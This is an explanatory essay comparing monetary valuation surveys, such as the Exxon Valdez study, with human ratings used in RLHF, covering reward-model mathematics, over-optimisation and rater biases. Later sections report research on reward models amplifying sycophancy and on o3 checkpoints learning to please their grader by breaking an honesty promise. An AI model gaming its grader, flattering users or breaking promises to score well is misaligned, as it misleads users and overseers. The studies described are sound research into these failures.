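# Disanalogies between monetary valuation surveys and human ratings of AI outputs

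## What do valuation surveys and AI rating tasks ask people to do?

Contingent valuation is a survey method for estimating the monetary value of things that nobody buys or sells, such as clean rivers, wild birds or an undeveloped coast. Interviewers describe a change, name a way of paying for it, and ask people whether they would pay. According to the OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, the economist Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the idea in 1947 and Davis ran the first study, on outdoor recreation, in 1963. Human rating of AI outputs is much newer. Companies that train AI models show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and use the choices to guide training. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

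Valuation surveys and AI rating tasks both turn people's judgments into numbers used to make decisions, and both deal with questions that have no known correct answer. Economists have argued for decades about how badly valuation surveys go wrong, and some researchers now expect the same failures in AI ratings. Whether they are right depends on how similar the two tasks are, so this section follows one example of each from start to finish.

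### A vote on escort ships

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. The State of Alaska prepared to sue for more than lost fishing and tourism. Many Americans who would never visit the Sound still cared that it stayed wild. Economists call the value these people placed on the Sound passive use value, or existence value. Because this value doesn't show up in what people buy, Alaska paid for a survey to measure it.

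Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, describe how they built the Exxon Valdez survey over 18 months and what it asked. Interviewers visited a random sample of American households and spent about 40 minutes with one person in each, nearly half of it on explanation. The interviewer showed maps and photographs, said that an estimated 75,000 to 150,000 birds had died, and added that no species faced extinction and that scientists expected the bird populations to recover within three to five years. The interviewer then described a programme in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through Prince William Sound for ten years, to prevent a second accident of the same kind and to contain the oil if one happened anyway. The oil companies and each household would pay a one-time tax towards it.

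Before the vote, the interviewer read out some reasons for voting no: the programme protects only one area, a household may have better uses for the money, and the tax may be more than it can afford. This was meant to make respondents feel that voting no was acceptable. The interviewer then asked whether they would vote for the programme if it cost their household a given amount, chosen at random from $10, $30, $60 and $120. Interviewers followed up with a higher amount after a yes and a lower one after a no.

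At $10, 67 percent voted for the programme, and at $120 only 34 percent did. Economists infer values from these votes rather than asking people to name them. Someone who accepts $30 and refuses $60 must be willing to pay an amount somewhere in between. With enough of these intervals, economists can estimate a curve showing how the share of households in favour changes as the price rises, and use it to calculate average willingness to pay. The average also depends on the shape the analyst gives the curve. With no assumption about shape, Carson and colleagues could say only that the mean was at least $53.60. A standard statistical distribution gave a mean of $97 and a median of $30, and letting about a fifth of households place no value on the programme lowered the mean to $79.

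Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, puts the national total at about $3 billion, roughly the $30 median multiplied by 100 million households. The $97 mean would give nearly $10 billion. Both figures are far larger than the $4 million at which other economists valued the lost days of recreation in the Sound. After receiving the results, Exxon settled for approximately $3 billion, so the case never came to trial. Two thirds of the settlement was for response and restoration, and the rest was for damage to natural resources.

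Most valuation surveys are done outside litigation. Analysts multiply the average stated value by the number of households affected and compare the total with the policy's cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the benefits of the Clean Water Act this way, and Carson lists studies on subjects as varied as vaccines in Africa, river pollution in Fuzhou and a new baseball stadium in Lexington, Kentucky. By 2011, a bibliography of such work had more than 7,500 entries from over 130 countries.

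### A choice between two poems

Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, gives a small example of an AI rating task. Two AI models are asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in neat rhyming couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other is looser, plays on the supposed three-second memory of goldfish, and leaves its fish hoping for fresh flakes or perhaps a castle. The rater has to decide which poem is better. A program can often check the answer to a sum or a piece of code, but developers turn to people's preferences where no such check exists.

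The rater sees both poems in full on the screen. In some interfaces the rater simply picks one, and in others the rater marks a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with or without a tie in the middle. In early work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, raters used an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced each mark to a single bit that recorded which answer was chosen and which was rejected. *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, describes this as common practice.

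Some raters are ordinary users who occasionally see two answers side by side in a chat product, but professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. According to Lambert, a fairly small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on long written instructions about what counts as better, and the buyer can expect to discard much of the early data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also stresses that raters are paid crowdworkers or contractors who work in managed production systems, not in a quiet laboratory. Developers publish little about any of this, and outsiders don't know how much of the feedback behind the newest models comes from people and how much from other AI models.

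Developers collect many choices like the one between goldfish poems, because a single choice is of little use to them. They use these choices to fit a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a score. They adjust the reward model until the answers that raters chose tend to score above the rejected ones, usually under the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a wider gap between two scores means a more predictable choice. Then they train the AI model itself to write answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field, describes the same two steps of learning a reward and then optimising against it.

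In that second step, the reward model scores answers that no rater has read. A valuation survey produces a figure that lawyers and officials can dispute, discount or ignore, whereas ratings produce a scoring rule that repeatedly shapes the AI model's behaviour without a similar opportunity for anyone to challenge it first.

### What goes wrong in valuation surveys

Exxon had paid for research of its own while it prepared for trial. After the settlement it held a conference to present the work, and the overall conclusion was that contingent valuation is unreliable. Friends and enemies of the method have since documented a good many failures. These nine come up most often, or matter most for the comparison with ratings:

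- Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real.
- Scope insensitivity means giving nearly the same value to very different amounts of a good.
- Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number, seen first, on a later valuation. In a survey the first price that the interviewer mentions can work this way.
- The gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept: people tend to demand more for going without a thing than they would give to get it.
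- Protest answers come from people who may well value the good but object to something in the question. They refuse to answer, or say zero, because they dislike taxes or think the polluter should pay.
- Payment vehicle effects are changes in the stated value that come from how the money would be collected, whether through a tax, a water bill or a donation.
- Order effects are changes that come from where a good or a question stands in a sequence.
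- Agreement bias, or "yea-saying" as the OECD chapter calls it, is saying yes to a proposed amount because a no would be embarrassing.
- Warm glow is the satisfaction of supporting a good cause. It can take the place of any value that people put on the particular good.

### The NOAA panel

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US government agency, had to write rules for damage claims under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 and decide whether those rules should allow valuation surveys. It asked a panel led by two Nobel-winning economists, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, with three more economists and a survey researcher.

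Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, found several of the criticisms compelling. In one study, people offered as much to keep 2,000 migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000, which the panel found hard to explain as a consistent set of choices. The panel also doubted that the average household would pay $50, or even $5, to prevent each of the many possible kinds of environmental damage, since the payments would soon take up a large part of its income. Few surveys had forcefully reminded people of this. Because passive use doesn't show up in behaviour, nobody can check the answers against outside evidence, so they should at least be consistent with each other.

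Because of these worries, the panel recommended asking people to vote on a programme at a stated price, since people do vote on things like school bonds but are rarely asked to name a price for a public good. Surveys should ask what people would pay, never what compensation they would want, because the first gives the lower figure. Interviewers should meet respondents in person, describe the programme accurately, and remind them of substitutes just before they vote. They should also let respondents give no answer, and ask them why they voted as they did. If two designs seem equally sound, researchers should choose the one that gives the lower estimate. The panel would judge a survey unreliable if its answers did not vary enough with the scale of the damage.

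The panel judged estimates from surveys that followed such rules "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". This endorsement was limited, because Arrow and colleagues expected stated values to be too high even in good surveys, saw no mechanical way to correct them, and left it to judges and juries to hear both sides argue about the number.

One of the panel's proposals gets less attention but is closer to AI ratings than anything else in its report. Market researchers had found that surveys measure relative demand better than absolute demand, so the panel suggested that the government value a few reference spills by some agreed method. Interviewers would then ask people whether they would pay more, less or about the same to prevent a new spill, compared with "Standard Spill A". Respondents would compare two spills, much as a rater compares two poems, without having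 to put a dollar figure on either.

### Hausman against Carson

The debate continued after the panel. Diamond and Hausman, in *Contingent Valuation* (1994), argued that when surveys can't be checked against market outcomes, they must at least pass tests of internal consistency, particularly adding-up tests, in which the value of a whole should equal the sum of the values of its parts, taken one after another. They knew of no survey that had passed. In 2012 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published two opposing conclusions in the same issue. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, reported that he had gone from doubting the method to being convinced it was hopeless. He cited three problems that remained after two decades of research: hypothetical bias, the large gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, and embedding, a group of faults that includes scope insensitivity.

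Hausman considered the last of these the hardest to cure because he thought respondents often have no stable preference to report and invent their answers during the interview. If so, better questionnaires will not help much, because there is nothing for them to measure. Hausman wanted public decisions to give such studies ["zero weight"](Hausman) until their problems were solved, and preferred to leave the matter to the political process, or to trustees who work out what it would cost to restore the damaged habitat.

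Carson replied that the bird survey had told respondents that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 were "about 2%", so similar answers for the two were not absurd. When the economist Michael Hanemann repeated the study with 1 percent and 10 percent of the birds at risk, willingness to pay differed clearly. Carson had also found 30 tests, each with separate groups of respondents, that rejected scope insensitivity. He added that economic theory predicts a wide gap between what people would pay for a public good and what they would accept to give it up, and that such gaps also appear in real markets.

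Carson distinguished good valuation surveys from experiments on hypothetical bias. In experiments where researchers tell one group that its answers affect nothing, stated values exceed real payments, with a median ratio of 1.35. A good valuation survey tells people that the government may act on the results and tax them accordingly. Across 83 studies and 616 comparisons, survey values averaged 0.89 of the values that economists inferred from behaviour, such as what people spend on travel to a fishing site. Carson also argued that the usual alternative to a survey is to count passive-use value as zero, which is hardly ever right.

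The 0.89 offers limited reassurance, because such a comparison needs a good that leaves some trace in behaviour, and passive use, which Alaska wanted to measure, leaves none. The scope tests are also limited. In two large surveys that Carson cites, people would pay almost twice as much for the larger good, which shows that size mattered but not that it mattered by the right amount. If people invent their answers, as Hausman charges, he needs to explain why their votes in favour fall steadily as the price rises. Both men also had earlier ties to the dispute. Carson led the economic side of the government's damage assessment for the spill, and Hausman edited the volume from Exxon's conference. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, replied to Hausman that dismissal was unwarranted and that the debate was still open, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

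### Who compares surveys with AI ratings, and on what ground

The most direct statement of the comparison is a short University of Stirling blog post, *AI-megeddon*, which moves from the *Exxon Valdez* survey to the ratings used in AI training. It takes from the economists the lessons that stated preferences shift with superficial changes to a question and move too little when the substance changes. It offers no data on ratings, so its case rests on analogy. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on survey science more broadly to argue that many ratings express no genuine preference. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, propose asking raters in AI training for their willingness to pay, as the economists do.

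There is a firmer, mathematical ground too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that fitting a reward model to pairwise comparisons amounts to estimating a binary logit, a standard model of choice between two options. Economists fit the same kind of model to votes in valuation surveys. If *t* is the tax, the probability of a yes is

Pr(yes | *t*) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(α − β*t*))]

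where α stands for the appeal of the programme and β for how strongly the tax puts people off. Half the voters say yes when *t* equals α/β, and that ratio is the estimate of willingness to pay. Both methods thus assume a hidden value that shows itself, with some noise, in a choice. But only the survey has a price in the formula, and it is the price that turns the result into dollars.

Valuation surveys and AI rating tasks share mathematics, but the judgments they collect may still differ. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) warn in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that costs, rewards and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that the differences cause problems in the foundations of RLHF. A rating may not be a stated preference in the economists' sense, because the rater picks an answer rather than only saying what would matter in picking one. *Abstract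 Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares people's stated priorities with their choices in one set of AI ratings. The priorities matched the broad qualities people rewarded but, on average, showed almost no alignment with the text features that the researchers had designed to represent those qualities.

In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) examine which of the economists' tests carry over to AI. They asked AI models to advise a household on a water-quality referendum, so the study provides no direct evidence about human raters, but its sorting of the tests is still useful. Checks on whether answers move in the right direction carry over unchanged because they don't require a true value. Three other concepts have no direct counterpart because they presuppose someone with something at stake: whether stated values match real payments, whether the format rewards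 truthful answers, and whether respondents believe that the survey matters.

Human raters fall between the two cases because they are paid for their work and don't face a tax. Five differences between the situations of raters and survey respondents could determine which of the nine failures also occur in AI ratings.

| Difference | In a valuation survey | In a rating task | Failures that may depend on it |
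|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | A yes would leave the household less money for other things | Preferring one answer uses up none of the rater's money | Hypothetical bias; the gap between willingness to pay and to accept |
| Payment vehicle | The question names a tax, fee or donation | The question names no payment | Protest answers; payment vehicle effects; anchoring on a price |
| Public good | Everyone gets the programme or nobody does, and households share the cost | The rater compares two answers; the trained model later serves many other people | Warm glow; reasons to answer untruthfully |
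| Inspection | The respondent relies on a description of something that does not exist yet | The rater can read both answers in full | Scope insensitivity; errors about qualities that reading cannot reveal |
| Repetition | One main question, after a long explanation | Many comparisons, with little riding on each | Order effects; agreement bias; careless answers |

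## Which rating errors end up in the trained model?

Many rating errors can't affect the trained model. Developers keep only the rater's choice between two answers, and in training they use the scores fitted to those choices only to make some answers more likely than others. An error that raises or lowers the rater's valuation of both answers by the same amount changes neither the choice nor the training. Simple algebra can therefore separate harmless errors from harmful ones before anyone looks at data.

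### From choices to scores, and from scores to behaviour

Under the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B depends on their hidden values, *r*_A and *r*_B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The function σ turns any gap in value into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. This is the same curve as in the voting formula, with a second answer in place of the tax. Fitting finds the scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

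If developers then trained the AI model for high scores alone, it could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model as it was before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard form of this problem and its exact solution:

π(*y*|*x*) ∝ π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β)

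Here *x* is the prompt and *y* an answer. π_ref is the probability that the reference model writes that answer, and π is the probability that the trained model does. The number β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β in the voting formula, which measured the effect of a tax. When β is small, the scores can move the model far from where it started. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows the direction in which the scores change the model.

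Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B gives the odds that the trained model writes one rather than the other:

π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] · exp((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β)

Both steps depend on the values only through the gap *r*_A − *r*_B, so one can judge whether a survey failure would matter in rating data by its effect on that gap.

### Errors that add the same amount to every answer

Suppose a rater is in a generous mood, or loves the topic, and values every answer to a prompt *k* points too highly. The gap between answers A and B is then (*r*_A + *k*) − (*r*_B + *k*), which equals *r*_A − *r*_B, so the rater makes the same choices and the trained model doesn't change.

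Rafailov and colleagues prove in general that two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities and the same best model if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, even if that amount is large for one prompt and small for another. The result about the best model also applies when developers ask for marks out of seven instead of comparisons. Generous marking would then raise the reward model's scores, but the extra points would have no effect when the developers trained the AI model.

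A valuation survey has no such protection, because its purpose is to measure the level of the answer. If every household overstates its valuation by $20, the total for 100 million households is $2 billion too high.

### Errors that multiply every value

Suppose raters value every answer at *c* times its true worth. The better answer still gets the higher value, so the rankings don't change. In the training formula, *cr*/β is the same as *r* divided by β/*c*, so the error has the same effect as a weaker penalty. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the one that works best will correct for the error without knowing about it.

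Raters choose between outputs instead of stating amounts, so the reward model gets its scale from how consistently they choose. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) explains why: if the values and the randomness in people's choices both grow by the same factor, every choice probability stays the same. The fitted gap between two outputs' values is therefore the true gap divided by the noise. A survey respondent who says $30 for something worth $10 to them triples the recorded value, whereas a rater who privately inflates every value threefold affects the data only if their choices also become more predictable. Hypothetical bias would do little harm to ratings if it were a uniform inflation.

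Economists face the same problem when they compare groups of consumers. A large coefficient in a choice model can mean that people care a lot about something, or only that they chose carefully. When one person's coefficients are all larger than another's by the same factor, *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* treats the first person's choices as less random.

How consistently raters reject a fault is a poor guide to how much it matters. Nearly every rater will reject an answer with dangerous medical advice, but also one with an obvious spelling mistake. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* points out that a reward model may therefore penalize both faults equally.

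So far the multiplier has been the same for everyone. Raters may differ, however, and Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each one a separate consistency, *c*_s:

P(A preferred to B by rater *s*) = σ(*c*_s (*r*_A − *r*_B))

A careful rater has a consistency of 1, someone who clicks at random has 0, and someone who reliably picks the worse answer has −1. The choices determine only the product of a rater's consistency and the value gap between the two answers, so Shejole and colleagues have to fix the overall scale by convention. They can then estimate from the choices alone which raters are more reliable.

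If raters agree about which answers are better and differ only in how consistently they choose them, pooling their choices changes the spacing between scores but not the order, as long as the comparisons cover the answers evenly. When raters disagree, differences in how strongly they prefer an answer can change which one wins. If one rater in four finds A better by 6 points, perhaps because B would be dangerous for that person, and the other three find B better by 1 point, A is better by 0.75 points on average. But the most the first rater can do is choose A almost every time, while the other three choose B 73 percent of the time, so B wins 55 percent of the pooled comparisons.

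Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this loss in general. They show that when raters differ, fitting one Bradley-Terry model to all of them ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. They measure the loss as the best average value that any permitted model could give users, divided by the average value that the trained model gives them. For RLHF with a limit on drift, the worst-case ratio grows at least exponentially as individual choices become more decisive. If each user supplies only one comparison, every method loses some value in at least some cases. These are worst-case results, so they don't measure how much is lost with ordinary raters and prompts. They do show that the reassuring result about multipliers holds only for multipliers that raters share.

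### Errors tied to a feature of the answer

Suppose instead that raters give extra credit for some feature *f* of the text, such as its length, at a rate of *b* points per unit. The gap they act on is then

(*r*_A − *r*_B) + *b*(*f*_A − *f*_B)

The second term is zero only if the two answers have the same amount of the feature. Otherwise it affects the raters' choices, and through them the reward model and then the trained model.

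Individual mistakes, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button, tend to cancel out in a large data set. A *shared error* is a mistake that many raters make in the same direction and that follows a feature of the output, such as its length. Adding raters doesn't remove a shared error. If most raters prefer long answers, collecting more ratings only measures that preference more precisely.

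A small example shows the effects of all three kinds of error. Answer A is truly worth 1.0 and answer B is worth 0.4, but B is 200 words longer. The last column gives the probability that the trained model writes A, assuming that the reference model wrote each answer half the time and that β is 0.1.

| What raters do | Value they give A | Value they give B | P(A preferred) | Trained model writes A |
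|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by the true values | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 99.8% |
| Add 2 to both | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.65 | 99.8% |
| Triple both, with the noise unchanged | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.86 | Over 99.9% |
| Add 0.5 for every 100 words by which B is longer | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.40 | 1.8% |

Adding 2 to both answers' scores changes nothing. Tripling the scores makes raters' choices more predictable, but A still scores higher. A developer who also tripled β would get exactly the model in the first row. The length bonus makes B score higher than A.

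The last two columns show that the length bonus affected the trained model more than it affected the raters. Among the raters, it reduced A's share of choices from 65 percent to 40 percent, a change that a person looking through the ratings might easily miss. The trained model went from choosing A nearly always to hardly ever choosing it.

### One wrong number, or a search for more of them

If the Alaska survey overstated the value of escort ships, the state would have made one excessive claim against Exxon. Nobody changed Prince William Sound to raise its valuation. An agency could in principle plan its programmes around whatever respondents overvalue, but it would need a new survey to test each plan.

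Training does something close to this automatically, because it keeps making high-scoring answers more likely. If 100 extra words add 0.5 points, 1,000 extra words add 5, more than eight times the real difference between A and B.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when a feature becomes more common. In the notation used here, their result is

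average *f* after training − average *f* before = Cov(*f*, exp(*r*/β)) / *Z*

The covariance and *Z*, the average of exp(*r*/β), are both computed over the reference model's answers. The feature becomes more common if it tends to occur in answers with a high exponentiated score, and rarer if it tends to occur in answers with a low one. If the reference model's answers don't vary in the feature, the covariance is zero and training doesn't change how common the feature is. When β is small, the exponential means that a few answers with extremely high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones.

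The formula doesn't distinguish good reasons for a high score from bad ones. Answers may grow longer in training because raters overvalue length or because longer answers are more complete, so an increase in length doesn't by itself show that raters made a mistake.

To trace a bias back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at pairs of answers in which only one has a given feature. They average the log odds that raters choose the answer with the feature. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, a positive average means that the reward model will on average score answers with the feature higher. The average can be negative even when raters favor the feature in most pairs, because a few overwhelming rejections can outweigh many narrow wins.

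They tested the prediction on raters' preference for answers that agree with the user. For each question in a set where the user suggests something false, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. As a simple substitute for training, they then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, a method known as best-of-*n*. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

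### Reward over-optimisation

If a reward model contains such errors, training a model harder to score well on it should at some point make the answers worse. AI researchers call this reward over-optimisation. It is hard to study with human raters because each new batch of answers would need many new ratings.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round the cost by letting a large reward model play the part of the human raters. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to fit smaller reward models, the proxies. Then they optimised against a proxy and watched the gold score. It rose at first, and later fell while the proxy's own score kept climbing. For best-of-*n* the gold score followed a simple curve,

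gold score = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The curve peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*, and beyond *d* = *a*/*b* the answers are worse than they were before any optimisation. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks. A penalty for drift did no more than stop the process earlier.

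The fall in true value must have come from either noise that isn't normally distributed or errors that depend on what the answer is like. Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy equalled the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would always raise the true value on average, only more slowly. With equal amounts of noise and real variation, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of true value.

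The gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as the better one, so rater error can't have caused this. The proxies went wrong by extending patterns in the labels to answers unlike those they had learned from. The experiment therefore shows how harmful searching with a flawed scoring rule can be, and that some flaws would remain even if every rater judged perfectly, but it doesn't show how much rating errors add to the harm.

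Some developers now skip the reward model and train directly on the chosen and rejected answers, a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this method also leads to over-optimisation, and that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length. Adding a correction for length didn't prevent the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

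The newest measurements bear on how far more data can help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that any method can get out of *M* comparisons when it may drift from the reference model by at most *K*, measured as KL divergence. Up to constants, the limit is

√(min{log *M*, *K*})

The smaller of the permitted drift and log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, limits the improvement. Allowing more drift than log *M* brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Adding data also helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log *M*) by only about 40 percent.

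They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, varying the number of comparisons over that range. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-*n* could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The formula accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the variation between these scores. In one set of runs, they added random noise to the choices, which made 33.6 percent of the labels wrong. The formula still fitted, though slightly less well.

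The pattern held even with a third of the labels wrong, which is good evidence that random mistakes do limited harm. But the noise in this test followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so the errors fell mostly where two answers were nearly equal and were unrelated to length or style. Aouad and colleagues did not test errors that lean in one direction, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work. If raters shared an error, the scores inferred from their comparisons would include it, and the square-root law would describe progress towards the wrong target.

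### What reward models overvalue

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence about actual features and actual people. It examines five habits common in AI writing: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. The researchers measured how much each habit alone changes a reward model's score. Comparing ordinary answers can't isolate that effect, since a long answer may also be a better one. They therefore had a language model rewrite an answer to show more of one habit and otherwise stay the same, then rewrite the result back, so that both versions in a pair had been through the rewriting process.

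For each habit, the study used 100 questions and collected three human judgments on every pair. It then compared the majority judgments with the preferences of four open reward models, all trained on the same public preference data. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50 percent. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than 50 percent. Across the five habits, the presence of the habit correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and at −0.12 with those of the human judges, who slightly disliked the habits.

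Some of the 39.4 percent must come from the judges, because a majority vote of three is noisy, so even a perfect reward model would sometimes disagree with it. But noise can't easily explain correlations with opposite signs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of the problem in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, raters chose it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4 percent. That slight preference might mean that technical words impress raters a little, or that people who know a subject both use its vocabulary and give better answers. In either case, the reward models learned a strong preference for jargon. A trained model can therefore overvalue a feature that raters overvalue only slightly or not at all. Valuation surveys have no comparable step that turns a weak pattern in the answers into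 a strong rule.

With lists, by contrast, reward models disagreed with the human judges least, at 12.6 percent, even though this was by far their strongest preference. They scored the version with a list higher 89.5 percent of the time, but the judges liked lists about as much. If people sometimes choose a tidy answer over a more accurate one, this test can't reveal the mistake, because it only measures where a reward model departs from the human majority. A comparison with valuation surveys is mainly about the errors that people share.

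The researchers also tried to correct the reward models by rewriting rejected answers to exaggerate one of the habits, then training the models to score the rewrites below the chosen answers. Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement rose by about four or five points for lists and flattery, where the reward models had not been more biased than people before the correction. To use this method, someone must first identify the feature and know whether the models reward it too much or too little.

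### Models that learn what the grader wants

In the cases so far, a model learns to exploit a rating error because some of its answers happen to have the feature the error rewards, and training reinforces them. A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and supplying it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

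A model that pleases its grader is difficult to distinguish from one that does what its developers want, because both behave the same way whenever the grader and the developers agree. To separate the two, the researchers trained one copy of the model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the roles reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

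The late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9 percent when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. In tests on trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also sided increasingly with the grader as training went on, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. Its behaviour changed comparatively little over the run when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

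The grader in these documents was an automated program that scores code, and the tests covered only coding tasks, so the link to human ratings is indirect. In the formula of Shapira and colleagues, a feature can spread only if the reference model's answers already vary in it. That limit would be relaxed if the same tendency develops under reward models fitted to human choices. A model trained on many texts about what impresses people could add a feature that its earlier answers never had, and training would reinforce it if the reward model overrated that feature as the raters do.

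## Which survey failures disappear when nobody is asked to pay?

A household voting on the escort ships weighs two outcomes that differ in two ways: after a yes, it has the ships but less money. Write *m* for the household's money, *t* for the tax, and *v* for the value it puts on each outcome. In the simplest model, where an extra dollar is worth the same in both cases, the household votes yes when

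*v*(ships) + *m* − *t* > *v*(no ships) + *m*

A rater who compares answers A and B has the same money whichever one wins, and so prefers A when

*v*(A) + *m* > *v*(B) + *m*

Money cancels out of human ratings of AI outputs, and raters are not asked to pay a tax *t*. They therefore can't make the mistakes that survey respondents make about *t*, so some survey failures don't occur in rating data. Other failures have causes that aren't specific to money, and those causes can distort ratings in a different form.

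### How much do people overstate what they would pay?

Economists usually measure hypothetical bias as the average stated value divided by the average real payment, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. Results vary widely between experiments, so several teams have pooled them in meta-analyses.

In a well-known early study, List and Gallet (2001) concluded that people overstate their values by a factor of about 3. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) found a median factor of 1.35, which Carson used to defend valuation surveys. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) pooled a larger set of private and public goods, while *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) covered only things people buy in shops.

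| Meta-analysis | Studies | Observations | Stated value divided by real payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | 58 | Mean about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 83 | Mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 462 | Mean 2.11, median 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | 115 | Average 1.21 |

Much of the disagreement comes from a few extreme results. The ratios that Murphy and colleagues collected run from 0.76 to 25.08. If four experiments had ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 10, their mean would be 3.4 and their median 1.3. So a factor of 3 and a factor of 1.35 can describe nearly the same evidence. People overstate by about a third in a typical experiment, and by far more in an occasional one.

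The teams also chose their experiments differently. List and Gallet included a 1987 study whose two ratios for willingness to accept were at least 17 times the average of the others. Its researchers measured real values with an auction and hypothetical values with an open-ended question, so the ratios mix the effect of real money with the effect of the auction. Murphy and colleagues left out comparisons that used different methods for real and hypothetical values, along with everything on willingness to accept.

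Newer experiments often include a correction, which lowers the average. In the data of Atozou and colleagues, the mean ratio is 2.52 without a correction and 1.42 with one. Some researchers use "cheap talk", warning respondents beforehand that people tend to overstate what they would pay. Others ask respondents afterwards how certain they are and adjust for the doubtful answers. Atozou and colleagues estimate that cheap talk lowers the ratio by about a quarter and the certainty question by almost half. The size of the second reduction suggests that much hypothetical bias comes from people who aren't sure what they would do.

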